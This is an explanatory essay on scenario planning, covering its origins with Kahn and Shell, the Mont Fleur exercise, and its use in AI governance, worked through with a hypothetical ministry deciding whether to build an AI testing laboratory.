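# Scenario planning for AI governance: how it is done, what it is good for, and where it falls short

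## What scenario planning is and how it came to AI policy

Scenario planning is a method for making decisions when the future is uncertain. Planners write several different accounts of how the coming years might go, then ask how their plans would fare in each. The method grew out of American military analysis in the 1950s, and the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell made it famous in the 1970s. Companies, armies and governments have used it since. Over the past decade, people who work on AI governance have also begun using it. AI governance means the laws, standards, institutions and international agreements that societies use to try to steer artificial intelligence.

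The vocabulary of scenario planning has long been muddled. *Defining scenario* (Spaniol, 2018) reports that scholars of the future freely admit their confusion about what "scenario" means, and traces the complaint back to 1991. *The Origins and Evolution of Scenario Techniques in Long Range Business Planning* (Bradfield, Wright and colleagues, 2005) repeats another writer's description of the available techniques as "methodological chaos".

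### Scenarios, forecasts and drivers

Suppose the technology ministry of a mid-sized country has a year to decide whether to build a state laboratory to test the most capable AI models for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks. Hiring and training the staff would take about three years, so the ministry cares less about AI today than about what its testers would face around 2030.

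A scenario is a story of how the present could turn into one particular future. In a scenario for the ministry, the leading developers might hand more and more of their research over to their own models and grow secretive as the race tightens. In 2028 they stop giving foreign governments access to new models before release. A year later criminals use one of those models to shut down a chain of hospitals. Parliament demands inspections within weeks, but no one who works for the state knows how to carry one out. A story with so many details almost certainly won't come true in exactly that form, but the team writing it only has to believe that it could happen and that thinking it through would teach the ministry something.

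A forecast is a statement of what will probably happen, usually with a date or a probability. For example, a forecaster might give a 40% chance that at least one leading developer refuses a government early access by the end of 2028. We can later check whether that happened and, over many forecasts, count how often the forecaster was right, which we can't do with the hospital story.

Drivers are the factors that shape the future in question. For the ministry they would include the pace of AI progress, the cost of training a model, relations between the United States and China, and the willingness of developers to let outsiders in. A critical uncertainty is a driver that matters a great deal and whose outcome nobody can foresee. The developers' willingness looks like one. The time it takes to train a good tester matters just as much, but the ministry already knows roughly how long that is,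 so it doesn't seem to be a critical uncertainty.

Pierre Wack ran Shell's scenario work for most of the 1970s. In *Scenarios* (1985), the first of two articles he wrote for the Harvard Business Review, he uses the term "predetermined elements" for events that have already occurred, or almost certainly will, but whose consequences have yet to unfold. For example, if heavy monsoon rain falls on the upper Ganges, the flood will reach Rishikesh within two days and Allahabad three or four days later. On Wack's account, much of the work in a good exercise is finding out which of the things that look uncertain are actually predetermined.

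Anyone with a plan already has a scenario, though it is usually unstated. If the ministry's draft budget assumes that developers will keep submitting their models voluntarily, that assumption is part of the ministry's implicit scenario, the future its current plans take for granted.

### The usual tests

*Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) collects the standard criteria for scenarios from the management literature. Each scenario should be plausible, internally consistent, relevant and challenging, and the scenarios in a set should differ from one another.

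A scenario is plausible if it could happen. It does not have to be likely, and many practitioners refuse to rank the scenarios in a set by likelihood. A scenario is consistent if its parts do not contradict each other. For example, a story in which developers shut out every outsider while the ministry's testers publish monthly findings on the newest models is inconsistent. Relevance depends on the reader. A vivid account of AI in the film industry could be plausible and consistent and still not help a ministry that has to decide about a testing laboratory. A challenging scenario goes against the organisation's usual expectations, as the end of voluntary access would for the ministry.

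Differentiation is the criterion that teams most easily fail without noticing. The scenarios in a set should differ in structure, not just vary one base case. Wack criticized planners who gave executives an oil price of $20 in one scenario and $40 in the next, because this only put numbers on an uncertainty everyone had already seen. Planners can easily make the same mistake with "fast, medium and slow AI progress". The three scenarios differ only in their dates if the developers, the ministry and the criminals behave the same way in each.

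Making scenarios more challenging tends to make them less plausible, and no formula settles how far to go. In 1967 the American futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener warned, in a passage quoted in Bradfield's *Scenario success criteria* (2012), that history tends to produce sequences of events that most observers would have found implausible beforehand, and sometimes even in retrospect. A team that rejects whatever seems far-fetched will therefore reject some of what is coming. Wack, however, always included one surprise-free scenario, although in his experience it rarely came true, because managers who recognised none of their own outlook in the set tended to feel threatened and reject all of it. In practice "plausible" means plausible to the people involved, so the choice of people matters a good deal.

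### Herman Kahn and the French school

Kahn had begun writing scenarios in the 1950s at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that worked for the American military. He was studying nuclear war, which had hardly any past cases to extrapolate from, so he wrote out sequences of moves and countermoves and asked where they might have gone differently. He left RAND in 1961 and founded the Hudson Institute, which sold the same methods to corporations. One of its early clients was Shell.

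Kahn and Wiener's *The Year 2000* (1967) carried the method beyond the military. It came out of a commission of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, whose journal, *Daedalus*, ran a shorter version of the argument in *Toward the Year 2000* (1967). In a remark quoted in a book review in American Scientist (1998), the commission's chairman, the sociologist Daniel Bell, described the aim as sketching "alternative futures", meaning the likely results of different choices, so that policymakers could see what they were choosing between. He said he was not trying to predict the future.

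Kahn and Wiener's lasting definition of a scenario is a hypothetical sequence of events constructed to focus attention on causal processes and decision points. Their chapter on method, available online as the Hudson Institute's *The Use of Scenarios*, gives several reasons for using scenarios. A scenario considers together events that a specialist would study separately. It brings out the branching points that depend on critical choices, so the analyst can explore each branch. It also weakens what they call "carry-over" thinking, the habit of assuming that the future will resemble the present, even when everybody agrees that 2000 cannot resemble 1965. The ministry's draft budget shows carry-over thinking when it assumes that voluntary cooperation will never run out. Toffler (1972) reprinted the chapter for a wider public in his anthology *The Futurists*.

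At about the same time, the philosopher Gaston Berger was developing a method in Paris called *la prospective*. Berger cared less about what might happen than about what a society ought to want, and his scenarios described desirable futures as guides for public policy. *Scenarios in Computing Research*, by Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, uses a common division of scenarios into those that ask what will happen, what can happen, or how to reach a specific target. People who follow Kahn still mostly ask what can happen, while those who follow Berger ask how to reach a target, so a French ministry official and an American strategist may mean quite different documents by "scenario".

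The traditions were never isolated from each other. In *How does Shell do scenarios*, Davis lists *la prospective* among the influences Wack acknowledged, along with the poet Paul Valéry and Vedanta philosophy.

### Pierre Wack at Shell

In the mid-1960s Shell planned with a system called Unified Planning Machinery, which looked six years ahead and in effect assumed that current trends would continue. Six years is a short horizon for a company that builds refineries, so Shell also commissioned longer studies. *‘No Solution to the Immediate Crisis’* (Turnbull, 2022), a historical study that draws on Wack's papers and the British National Archives, describes a report by Ted Newland, a former air force pilot who had overseen Shell's operations in Nigeria. Newland estimated that by 2000 the world would need another 110 million barrels of oil a day, and thought the industry was unlikely to find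 them without causing tension between states.

Wack first tried scenarios in 1970, at Shell's French subsidiary. The company did not know whether natural gas would be plentiful or scarce, or whether the French state would keep favouring national oil firms or liberalise under European pressure. Crossing these two uncertainties, each with two outcomes, gave four scenarios. This two-by-two matrix later became the method's trademark, but Wack was unimpressed because the four scenarios led to obvious, simplistic and conflicting strategies. He came to call such work "first-generation", useful for finding better questions but not as a basis for a decision.

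Wack moved to London in 1971. According to Harvard Business Review (2013), the head of planning brought him in to win the attention of Shell's most senior executives, but he did not succeed at first. His first set of scenarios there described a surprise-free future, one in which the oil-producing states tripled their tax take, one with half the expected economic growth, and one in which coal and nuclear power gained ground. The scenarios were consistent and covered a wide span. Wack sums up the executives' reaction as "So what!" because they did not know what to do with the scenarios.

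The executives routinely decided whether to risk $5 million or $50 million on a drilling site, so he did not think they lacked nerve. In those decisions they could reason from geological theory and comparable rock formations, but the scenarios gave them no basis for judging the uncertainties they presented. The ministry's scenarios would meet the same indifference if its team only combined fast or slow AI progress with open or closed developers.

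The planners' next step seems the part of Shell's practice most worth copying. They went through the producing countries one at a time and asked what each would want. Iran's reserves would grow for about five years and then shrink, whatever the scenario, so Iran would sooner or later prefer higher prices to higher output. Saudi Arabia would earn more than it could usefully spend, and oil left in the ground would hold its value better than money in a bank. No country had both enough reserves to meet the demand that the oil companies expected and enough desire for revenue to pump them. Existing conditions had largely determined the tight market of the mid-1970s, which had looked like one possibility among several.

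In September 1972 Wack presented the result to top management as six scenarios in two families. In the A family, supply broke down around 1975, when the producers and the companies were due to renegotiate their price agreement, and the three versions differed in whether private firms, governments or nobody dealt with it. The B family assumed that enough oil would somehow turn up. It was meant to expose Shell's own implicit scenario, in which the company went on drilling, building refineries and ordering tankers for an ever larger market. One B scenario, called "three miracles", required every oil province to yield large new reserves at the same time. It also required the producing countries to deplete their fields as fast as consumers wanted while inflation eroded the proceeds, and it left no room for a war, an accident or a sudden rise in demand, because the system would have no spare capacity.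 Managers who found these conditions implausible had to give up the assumption behind their plans.

The ministry could do the same with its draft budget by listing everything that must hold for voluntary access to last until 2030. Every leading developer would have to keep cooperating, including firms that do not exist yet and firms in unfriendly countries, and commercial competition could never make a week's delay too expensive. If it seems very unlikely that all these conditions will hold, the case for the laboratory changes, even though nobody has predicted what will happen.

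Top management liked the presentation, extended scenario planning to the central offices and the larger national companies, and decided to warn governments informally. Over the following months, however, Wack found that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were acting on what they had heard. The scenarios had aroused some intellectual interest but did little to change behaviour, like "water on a stone". This disappointment shaped his later writing.

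Wack concluded that his team should have tried to change how decision-makers saw the world, instead of trying to write a document that would not embarrass them when later compared with events. His second article opens with the same complaint about someone else's work. A well-known futurist had shown him six scenarios, and Wack told him that they were beautifully written but impenetrable, and that managers would not know what to do with them.

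### How far the Shell legend holds up

In October 1973, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, Arab oil producers cut their output and placed an embargo on several importing countries. Within months the price of oil had roughly quadrupled, to nearly $12 a barrel. Business schools tell the story that Shell's planners had seen this coming, so Shell was ready when its competitors were not. The story has been embellished in retelling. *How scenarios help navigate an uncertain world* (2022), published by the English accountancy institute ICAEW, describes Shell setting up its scenario group in the late 1960s to consider hypothetical events such as the emergence of a powerful energy cartel, which then appeared as OPEC, the oil producers' organisation. But OPEC was founded in 1960, years before the group was set up.

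A fairer test is to look at what the planners wrote down. Michael Jefferson, an economist who joined the scenario team in January 1974, has gone back through the planning documents and cites them by date and page in *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition* (2022). Turnbull's archival work and Wack's own account fill in the rest.

| Date | Document or talk | What it held | Source |
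| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January 1971 | Forecast of the producer governments' share of oil revenue | No oil price above $2.75 a barrel by 1975, or above $3.50 by 1985 | Jefferson |
| June 1971 | Wack's talk to fellow executives | Surprise-free, "crisis" and coal-and-nuclear futures; little reaction | Turnbull |
| September 1972 | Six scenarios in two families | Supply disruption around 1975 in the A family | Wack |
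| January 1973 | *Scenarios for 1973 Planning Cycle* | Highest price $6.15, in the "Energy Crisis" scenario; a break in price and supply before 1980 | Jefferson |
| May 1973 | Report on oil and the world economy, known informally as the "Pink Book" | One scenario, which the report itself called "an extreme assumption"; an appeal to governments to act | Jefferson, Turnbull |

Shell's planners were right about the direction of change and the reasons for it, but they expected the break about two years too late, and their highest price was about half of what buyers soon had to pay. They had said from the start that they were not predicting, so errors of this size hardly count against the exercise, though they do count against the legend that Shell predicted the oil shock.

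Turnbull notes that Shell was not the only oil company to warn the consuming countries of shortages, a reasonable fear given OPEC's growing strength. Jefferson recalls that before he joined Shell, the chairman of its British parent company also asked him about future oil prices, and he answered $10 to $12. This recollection is half a century old and makes him look good, so it is less reliable than his quotations from the scenario books, which anyone with access to the books can check.

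Even the most famous image, "the rapids", has an uncertain date. It refers to the white water that a canoeist hears around the bend. Wack's 1985 article places it in the scenarios of 1973. Jefferson first finds the term in a report of October 1974, a year after the embargo, and credits it to a colleague, Gareth Price. The river drawing that Turnbull reproduces comes from the same report. A profile of Wack in strategy+business gives the date as 1975. Wack may already have been talking of rapids in 1973, but the metaphor may also have been misremembered as coming before the embargo, when it would have seemed more prescient.

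Whether the scenarios changed what Shell did is harder to settle. Wack himself says the embargo convinced any managers who still had doubts, so the news was part of what changed their minds. He credits the scenarios with preparing the company for slow growth and pushing it to decentralise further, so that each national company could respond in its own way. The historian Bretton Fosbrook doubts that they affected operations much, and attributes the method's reputation largely to later work by Wack and two gifted publicists, the former Shell planner Napier Collyns and the journalist Art Kleiner. Turnbull accepts much of this but replies that Wack's papers show the scenarios did influence the company, and that British government files show they also influenced, less directly, the Heath government's response to the crisis.

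Jefferson's evidence supports the view that Shell acted on its scenarios, but at least one of the resulting investments failed. The early work identified coal and nuclear power as alternatives to oil. In 1973 Shell bought half of Gulf General Atomics, a maker of nuclear reactors, but by 1981 it had concluded that the reactor would never be profitable and had sold its share to its partner. Shell's head of planning later said that the scenario work had led directly to the coal and nuclear investments. In Jefferson's experience, the scenarios were most useful for talking managers out of plans, such as expanding in chemicals in 1975 and in refining in 1981. To settle the argument, one would need to compare Shell's spending on tankers and refineries after 1973 with that of its main competitors, then work out how much of any difference came from the planners.

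Jefferson's recollections also cast doubt on the popular claim that Wack anticipated the second oil shock, which followed the Iranian revolution of 1979. Jefferson remembers having a hunch in 1976 that opposition would bring down the Shah, and only one person on the scenario team agreeing with him. By June 1978 the planners' documents did mention a coup in Saudi Arabia or Iran as a possible political accident. Wack taught others to question their implicit scenarios, but Jefferson writes that he and Newland were "incorrigible optimists" who favoured a scenario of returning prosperity, A New Belle Epoque, over the gloomier one that most of their colleagues believed. Jefferson is partly settling an old score, and he says openly that his memories differ from those of others involved. Still, experience with scenarios probably doesn't make anyone immune to wishful thinking.

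Apart from questions of accuracy, historians have objected that scenarios can serve the interests of those who write them. Shell had a stake in which futures governments considered possible. Turnbull shows that in October 1973 its planners visited officials in the consuming countries and presented a crisis scenario and a remedy, energy conservation, that would also weaken the case for nationalising oil. Jenny Andersson, another historian, argues that Shell's scenarios habitually contrasted a harmonious world of markets with a chaotic one of state action. A set of scenarios can meet all the standard criteria (plausibility, consistency, relevance and challenge) and still steer its readers. The same concern applies when an AI company offers to run a free scenario workshop for the ministry.

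### From Shell to consultants and to South Africa

Peter Schwartz, who succeeded Wack at Shell, founded Global Business Network in 1987 with Collyns and others. The Californian consultancy ran scenario exercises for companies and governments. Schwartz's 1991 book, *The Art of the Long View*, gave general readers a procedure for building scenarios, centred on the two-by-two matrix.

The matrix became so popular that other techniques were neglected. *The Current state of scenario development* (2007) counts more than two dozen techniques for developing scenarios and calls it unfortunate that most practitioners know only this one. The survey credits the matrix to Wack, which is odd because he found crossing two obvious uncertainties useless in France in 1970. A defender could fairly answer that a careful consultant chooses the two axes only after long research into all the drivers, which Wack's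 French team had not done, but workshops that start from the empty grid skip that research.

In *Scenario Planning*, a 1995 article in MIT Sloan Management Review, the American decision researcher Paul Schoemaker drew on psychology to present the method as a remedy for overconfidence and tunnel vision. He opens with a US secretary of war who found the idea of aeroplanes sinking battleships so absurd that he offered to stand on the bridge while somebody tried. Schoemaker argues that people anchor on the present and adjust too little, struggle to give due weight to futures they have never pictured, and put too narrow a range around their estimates. But when he asked people to think of reasons for extreme outcomes, their ranges sometimes shrank, because they did not believe their own reasons. That should concern anyone who writes extreme scenarios. Wack had met the same resistance from managers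 who were shown only futures that seemed alien to them.

Up to this point, scenario planning had mostly served single organisations that wanted to protect themselves. In South Africa, people used it to discuss the future of the whole country. After Wack retired, he worked there for the mining group Anglo American, and in the mid-1980s one of its executives, Clem Sunter, toured the country with a talk that contrasted a "high road" of negotiation with a "low road" of confrontation. In September 1991, when apartheid was ending and nobody had agreed on what would follow, Pieter le Roux of the University of the Western Cape invited 22 people to the Mont Fleur conference centre outside Stellenbosch. The group included members of the African National Congress and other parts of the left, trade unionists, business people and academics, many of whom had spent years as opponents. Adam Kahane, who came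 from Shell's planning staff, facilitated.

Over three workshops the group settled on four stories, distinguished by a series of questions. If the parties failed to negotiate a settlement, the result was Ostrich, in which a white government kept its head in the sand. If they reached a settlement but the transition dragged on indecisively, the result was Lame Duck. A quick transition followed by reckless public spending led to Icarus, a rise that ended in a crash. In the fourth story, Flight of the Flamingos, everyone rose slowly together. The questions are Kahn's branching points in a form that newspaper readers could follow. In 1992 the group published the stories as a newspaper supplement and presented them to political parties and companies.

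The Mont Fleur group had no common strategy to test, and its members could not have agreed on one. They came away with a shared vocabulary and got to know each other a little. Admirers say the Icarus scenario helped turn the ANC towards cautious budgets, and one participant, Trevor Manuel, later became finance minister. But the party was under many other pressures to budget cautiously in those years, and the evidence for Icarus's influence is mainly what participants have said since. Similar doubts apply to the whole field, since Bradfield's 2012 thesis found a literature of practitioners' anecdotes and very little rigorous research.

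### Arrival in AI policy

AI governance adopted all of these versions at once. In February 2017, researchers from universities, civil society and industry met in Oxford to consider how criminals, terrorists and governments might misuse AI. Their report, published a year later, included short invented scenarios of attacks on computers, people and political systems. Around the same time, a group at Cambridge began developing a role-play about the race to build advanced AI, which became the game Intelligence Rising.

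Academic interest in scenarios followed. Barnett and colleagues searched the main digital library of computer science and found 59 studies published between January 2015 and January 2025 that used scenarios to explore emerging technologies. The yearly count averaged two up to 2020 and reached 15 in 2024. AI was the main subject of 21 papers, all but one of them published in 2022 or later. Most of this work explores what people need, fear or value in a technology, which makes it closer to Mont Fleur than to Shell.

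Governments began using scenario planning for AI in 2023. Ahead of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park that November, the British Government Office for Science published five scenarios for the most advanced AI in 2030, including one in which the technology disappoints. Think tanks took up the method in earnest in 2025. That April, the AI Futures Project, a small group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, released *AI 2027*, a detailed narrative that leads to superhuman AI and then splits into two endings. It reached far more readers than any government document on the subject. The group offered it as something near its best guess of how and when events would unfold, so by the definitions above it is partly a forecast in the form of a story. The same year, the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels published a set of contrasting scenarios for advanced AI, and RAND, where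 Kahn had started, was running crisis games on the subject. In 2026 the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, described four paths for AI progress to 2030, ranging from a stall to an acceleration.

The imaginary ministry could download most of these in an afternoon and save its team weeks of work on the drivers. As they stand, they would fail the test of relevance, since none of their writers had to decide whether one mid-sized country should spend three years training its own testers.

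## Choosing between scenarios and forecasts, and saying what the exercise is for

The ministry's team will therefore have to write its own scenarios, or at least rework existing ones. It should first check which of its questions need scenarios, because a forecast would answer some questions better and more cheaply.

Peter Scoblic studies foresight in national security, and Philip Tetlock is a psychologist who ran some of the largest forecasting tournaments. In *A Better Crystal Ball* (2020), they argue that a question suits a forecaster if a clairvoyant could answer it without asking what it meant. "Will the developers stay cooperative?" fails this test, but "Will any of these five developers refuse our written request for early access before the end of 2027?" passes.

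The choice also depends on how far ahead the ministry is looking. Scoblic and Tetlock report that even the best forecasters do little better than random guessing when they look three to five years ahead. The ministry's testers would be ready in about three years, so it can sensibly commission forecasts about access and hiring next year, but it will need another method for 2030.

Scenarios, unlike forecasts, have no simple score, and the National Academy of Public Administration's *The Value of Strategic Foresight* (2016) concedes that their value is less obvious. An organiser who hasn't stated the exercise's purpose beforehand will have almost nothing to judge it by. Most exercises have one of four purposes, and each calls for different questions and a different product.

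### Bringing out implicit assumptions

Lang and Ramírez (2024), in *How Ghost Scenarios Haunt Strategy Execution*, call an organisation's implicit scenario a "ghost scenario". They explain why it stays hidden with the drawing that looks like either a vase or two faces. Viewers can't see both at once, and planners likewise focus on the plan and lose sight of the future around it. Ordinary planning tools don't help much, because lists of strengths and weaknesses, stakeholder maps and even war games are usually all based on the same unstated future.

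Their example is the British railways, where trains slowed or stopped in July 2022 because rails bent in air temperatures above 40°C. They write that engineers had designed the track for air no hotter than 27°C. That figure seems to be a mistake, since 27°C is the rail temperature at which British track is free of stress. Their point still holds, because the engineers had designed the track for a particular climate and few people thought of that as an assumption.

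Ramirez, Lang and colleagues, in *A Faster Way to Build Scenarios That Yield Strategic Insight*, describe how two companies identified their assumptions. Fazer, a Finnish maker of sweets and bread, began by asking what would happen if sales volumes fell by a tenth or more. Its planners decided that such questions focused too much on Fazer and too little on the world around it. They instead interviewed senior managers, listed 15 assumptions they all recognised, and asked the management team to choose the few that mattered most. Managers had been treating climate change mainly as a matter of cutting emissions. A scenario in which it badly damaged the crops Fazer buys made them think about their suppliers. Unum, a British insurer, drew its list of assumptions from strategy documents, board minutes and company announcements. It then gave workshop groups cards with opposing claims, such as AI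 creating skilled jobs and AI displacing workers widely, and asked them to work out how such outcomes could come about by 2040.

Two of the article's four authors work for these companies, so its account of how well things went should be read with some caution. The procedure is easy to copy, though. Before anyone shows them a scenario, the ministry's organiser could ask the officials who drafted the budget to complete the sentence "This only works if..." ten times, alone and on paper. The aim is a single page of assumptions that the officials accept as their own, including two or three that they now doubt and the budget line that depends on each. If they read the page and say that nobody believes this, the organiser has not identified their assumptions.

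### The future that an AI rule takes for granted

Laws also have implicit scenarios. The European Union's AI Act, for example, has a rule for general-purpose models that makes sense in a particular kind of future. A company that uses more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train such a model must normally notify the European Commission, assess the model for serious risks and reduce them. The Commission's AI Office can demand documents and, if those are not enough, evaluate the model itself.

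| Question | What the rule assumes | What could go differently |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who builds the most capable models? | A few identifiable companies that want to sell those models in Europe | They keep the best models for themselves, or leave the European market |
| How fast do the models improve? | Slowly enough for officials to revise the threshold and the duties in time | AI speeds up AI research, and the rule is out of date within months |
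| Whom can officials inspect? | Any developer whose model matters, because it has a European business to lose | The important work goes on in foreign data centres, out of officials' reach |

The Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance* gives reasons to doubt every row. Companies elsewhere build most of the leading models. Large technology firms have repeatedly threatened to withdraw services from whole regions. The Act took more than three years to pass, and the centre expects it to be hard to amend. Satellites can spot a large data centre but can't show what its owner is training there.

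The second row allows a rough calculation. The centre cites an estimate that algorithms become about three times more efficient each year. If that continues, a model that takes 10^25 operations to train today will take about a ninth as many, or roughly 10^24, in two years. A company could then build an equally capable model while staying well below the threshold. The Commission can change the threshold, so the assumption is that it will do so quickly enough.

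Suppose a second scenario drops only the assumption that the best models go on sale in Europe. By 2028 the leading developers use their strongest models for their own research and sell Europeans weaker ones, which pass every test. There are still only a few developers, progress is no faster than officials expected, and the AI Office can inspect anything on the European market. Then thieves copy one of the unreleased models and use it against European hospitals. The Act mainly covers models that companies place on the market, so the AI Office has excellent records of the weaker models but not of the stolen one.

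Participants can now discuss specific responses, such as Europe making reports on unreleased models a condition of selling there, or seeking an agreement with the governments where the developers are based. If the scenario had also doubled the speed of progress and made half the developers work in secret, participants could not have told which change made the rule fail. A later scenario should probably break several assumptions at once, since they may well fail together.

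### Giving people from different fields a shared vocabulary

People in the ministry use the word "access" in at least three ways. A lawyer means a right to demand documents, an engineer means permission to run thousands of queries, and a security official perhaps means a copy of the model itself. All three can sign a paper recommending "continued access" and discover a year later that they meant different things by it.

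Shahar Avin, a Cambridge researcher, argues in *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* (2024) that no tool can reliably predict the future of AI, but that good ones widen the range of futures people consider and give them a shared language for discussing which to seek or avoid. The paper reviews these tools, starting with novels and films. Films reach the most people and mislead them the most, because they have to entertain, they tend to give AI a body, and scriptwriters aren't held accountable for bad forecasts. Books by specialists contain better arguments, but each covers the subject from one discipline, and their disagreements can leave readers unable to act. Surveys record what people believe but little of why. Mixed groups can combine these partial views, although a narrow group tends towards groupthink and a broad one can become unmanageable.

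Avin concluded that realistic role-plays, informed by data and open to people from many fields, were getting too little attention. This conclusion led to the Cambridge game Intelligence Rising. Parts of his survey are now dated. He found no participatory workshops on long-term AI, but there have been many since.

To build a shared vocabulary, the organiser needs to get participants to be specific. Each could describe what losing access would look like from their own desk on a particular Monday morning, and the group could then compare answers. INFER, a forecasting programme for American policymakers, says that breaking a risk into factors and signals helps officials, analysts and scientists agree on what to watch. This is the programme's description of its own service, but it seems plausible. Success would be a page of agreed definitions, and scenario names that officials still use in meetings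 months later. The Mont Fleur group got this far with its ostrich and flamingo scenarios.

A shared vocabulary can also hide a disagreement. If the lawyer and the engineer agree on the term "tier-two access" but disagree about whether the state should have it, the disagreement should be recorded on the definitions page.

### Testing a policy

Here the participants test the same draft rule or budget against each scenario and look for the point at which it fails. They usually hope to find a robust option, a policy that does acceptably well in every scenario even if it is best in none.

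Corin Katzke describes a test of this type in a 2024 essay for Convergence Analysis, a research group that works on the risks of advanced AI. Two legal researchers, Hua and Belfield, asked how well EU competition law would hold up as AI developed. They varied five factors: which input matters most to progress, how fast AI develops, what it can do, how many comparable developers there are, and who those developers are and how they get on. The first four factors have three possible values each and the last has six, which gives 486 combinations. Hua and Belfield considered each factor separately. Katzke objects that some effects appear only when factors are combined. For example, we might want advanced AI to arrive later if making it safe is hard, and sooner if making it safe is easy. The objection is fair, but 486 scenarios are too many to discuss one by one, and ways to reduce the number come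 later.

The organiser has to ask who does what. "Would the laboratory be useful in this scenario?" is likely to get a vague answer. A better prompt is "It is March 2029, the hospitals are down, and the laboratory has 40 staff. Whom do they telephone, and what can they legally demand?" In the scenario from the previous section, where developers cut off foreign governments in 2028, the laboratory would spend a year with trained testers and no new models to test. After the attack it would be indispensable, provided that a law already compelled developers to give it access. The law may therefore matter as much as the laboratory the ministry set out to decide on.

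A successful test produces a list of failures, each with the scenario in which it occurs, and at least one amendment to the policy. If the draft passes every scenario unchanged, the scenarios were probably too easy. With enough data, the team can also run such tests numerically.

### Finding the questions worth forecasting

The easy questions to ask forecasters about AI are often useless. Whether a model reaches a certain test score by June, for example, may have no bearing on a laboratory's decisions. Scenarios help by showing where possible futures diverge, so that forecasters can estimate which path is more likely.

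RAND now sells help with this step. Its published example starts with how to position NATO forces in Poland, moves to whether Russia will invade Latvia, Estonia or Lithuania by 2027, and then narrows to how long Russia would need to rebuild its tank forces after the fighting in Ukraine ends. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues drew 75 questions about AI risk from interviews with 21 AI specialists and three "superforecasters", people with outstanding records on general forecasting questions. They ranked the questions by value of information, which measures how much the answer is expected to change someone's mind about the larger issue.

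To illustrate a simple version of the measure, suppose the ministry sees a 50% chance that it will need its own testers by 2030 and is considering two questions.

- Will a leading developer refuse a government early access next year? The ministry thinks this 25% likely. A yes would raise its 50% to 80%, and a no would lower it to 40%. The expected change is 0.25 × 30 + 0.75 × 10 = 15 percentage points.
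- Will a new model beat the current record on a well-known mathematics test next year? The ministry thinks this 90% likely. A yes would leave it at 50.2%, and a no would take it to 48.2%. The expected change is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 1.8 = 0.36 points.

The ministry should pay for a forecast on the first question. To set it up, the organiser has to ask participants which event in the next year or so would shift them from one scenario to another, and by how much. The result is a handful of questions that pass the clairvoyance test, each with a note on which decision would change.

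### How well people have forecast AI

Katzke's argument for scenarios starts from the weakness of AI forecasting in early 2024. In the largest survey of AI researchers, respondents disagreed widely, and their answers changed with the wording of the question. The researchers who ran it warned against treating the answers as a reliable guide to the truth. Forecasters usually begin with a base rate, which is how often similar things have happened before, but nobody has one for machines that outperform humans at nearly everything.

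Their record was correspondingly modest. One analysis of a 2019 tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus found that its crowd only narrowly beat chance on AI progress. A second analysis, of a different set of questions, was more favorable, though it also found that AI questions are harder than most. Katzke gives the crowd a Brier score of 0.207 on yes-or-no questions. This score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, so perfect foresight scores 0 and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

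AI experts may have been bad at forecasting, and forecasters may have known too little about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute put the two groups together in a tournament on threats to humanity's survival and paid them to persuade each other. After months of argument, they still disagreed widely about AI. Katzke concluded that people working on AI governance should use scenarios alongside forecasts, to evaluate strategies and to find out what to ask forecasters.

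Events have since settled some of the shorter-term questions. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced that their systems had performed at gold-medal level on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for top school pupils. The institute's review of its tournament found that the superforecasters had put the chance of this by 2025 at 2.3%, and the experts at 8.6%. Both groups had also underestimated progress on several standard AI tests. *AI 2027*, the best-known scenario, overestimated progress. Early in 2026 the AI Futures Project graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 and estimated that measurable progress had run at roughly two-thirds of the predicted pace.

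So the forecasters most respected for their general record underestimated progress, and a group of enthusiasts for fast timelines somewhat overestimated it. We can't tell from a few such results who is right about extinction, but they do suggest that the ministry should include a scenario with faster progress than the forecasting crowd expects, and that it shouldn't plan on the fastest scenario in circulation.

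Katzke's case has a gap, because poor forecasts don't make scenarios any better. The people who misjudged the mathematics contest would also be writing the scenarios. A scenario can't be wrong in the way a forecast can, but only because its writer never said it would happen. The ministry still has to decide whether to spend the money. Katzke recognizes this difficulty. He writes that a strategy that works in every scenario would be ideal, but most will work in some and fail in others, and then somebody has to decide which scenarios are more likely.

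### Whether to attach probabilities

Many scenario planners refuse to assign probabilities to their scenarios. Ramirez and colleagues explain that in the tradition taught at Oxford, people use scenarios when nobody can judge the odds. Herman Kahn had no past nuclear wars to count, and the ministry has no earlier transitions to advanced AI, so a figure of 15% would suggest knowledge that nobody has. Another worry is that managers who see 60% next to one scenario and 10% next to another will plan for the first and stop reading the second, when the exercise was meant to make them think about the second.

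Forecasters answer that people assume odds anyway, but badly and without saying so. A budget that assumes voluntary access will last until 2030 is a large bet that it will. According to Lawfare, Sherman Kent, who shaped American intelligence analysis after the Second World War, said he would rather be a bookie than a poet. Scoblic and Tetlock point to a set of scenarios that RAND published in 2020, in which China in 2050 is triumphant, ascendant, stagnant or imploding. A range that wide gives a general little help in deciding what to buy.

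There is good evidence that precise probabilities are more informative than verbal categories, at least for short-range questions. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2017) rounded 888,328 forecasts from a geopolitical tournament to match the vaguer categories that analysts use, such as "likely" and "very likely", and the forecasts consistently became less accurate. But the tournament's questions were precisely worded and soon had answers, so the result doesn't show that anyone can tell a 60% chance from a 70% chance when forecasting the world of 2035.

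The forecasters' other complaint concerns stories as such. Each added detail makes a story more convincing and less likely. The ministry's hospital scenario had roughly five steps. Developers hand over much of their research to their models, they grow secretive, they cut off foreign governments, criminals use a new model to shut down hospitals, and parliament demands inspections. Suppose each step is 80% likely, given that all the earlier ones have happened. The chance of the whole story is then

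0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33.

If a scenario has five steps and each is 80% likely given the ones before it, the full story has a 33% chance of happening. If each step is only 50% likely, the chance is 3%. A reader who finds each step plausible will probably think the whole story much more likely than it is. Scoblic and Tetlock give the example that people may judge a war with China over a clash in the Taiwan Strait more likely than a war with China from any cause, even though the second includes the first. In earlier experiments, Tetlock found that working through scenarios could inflate experts' probability estimates.

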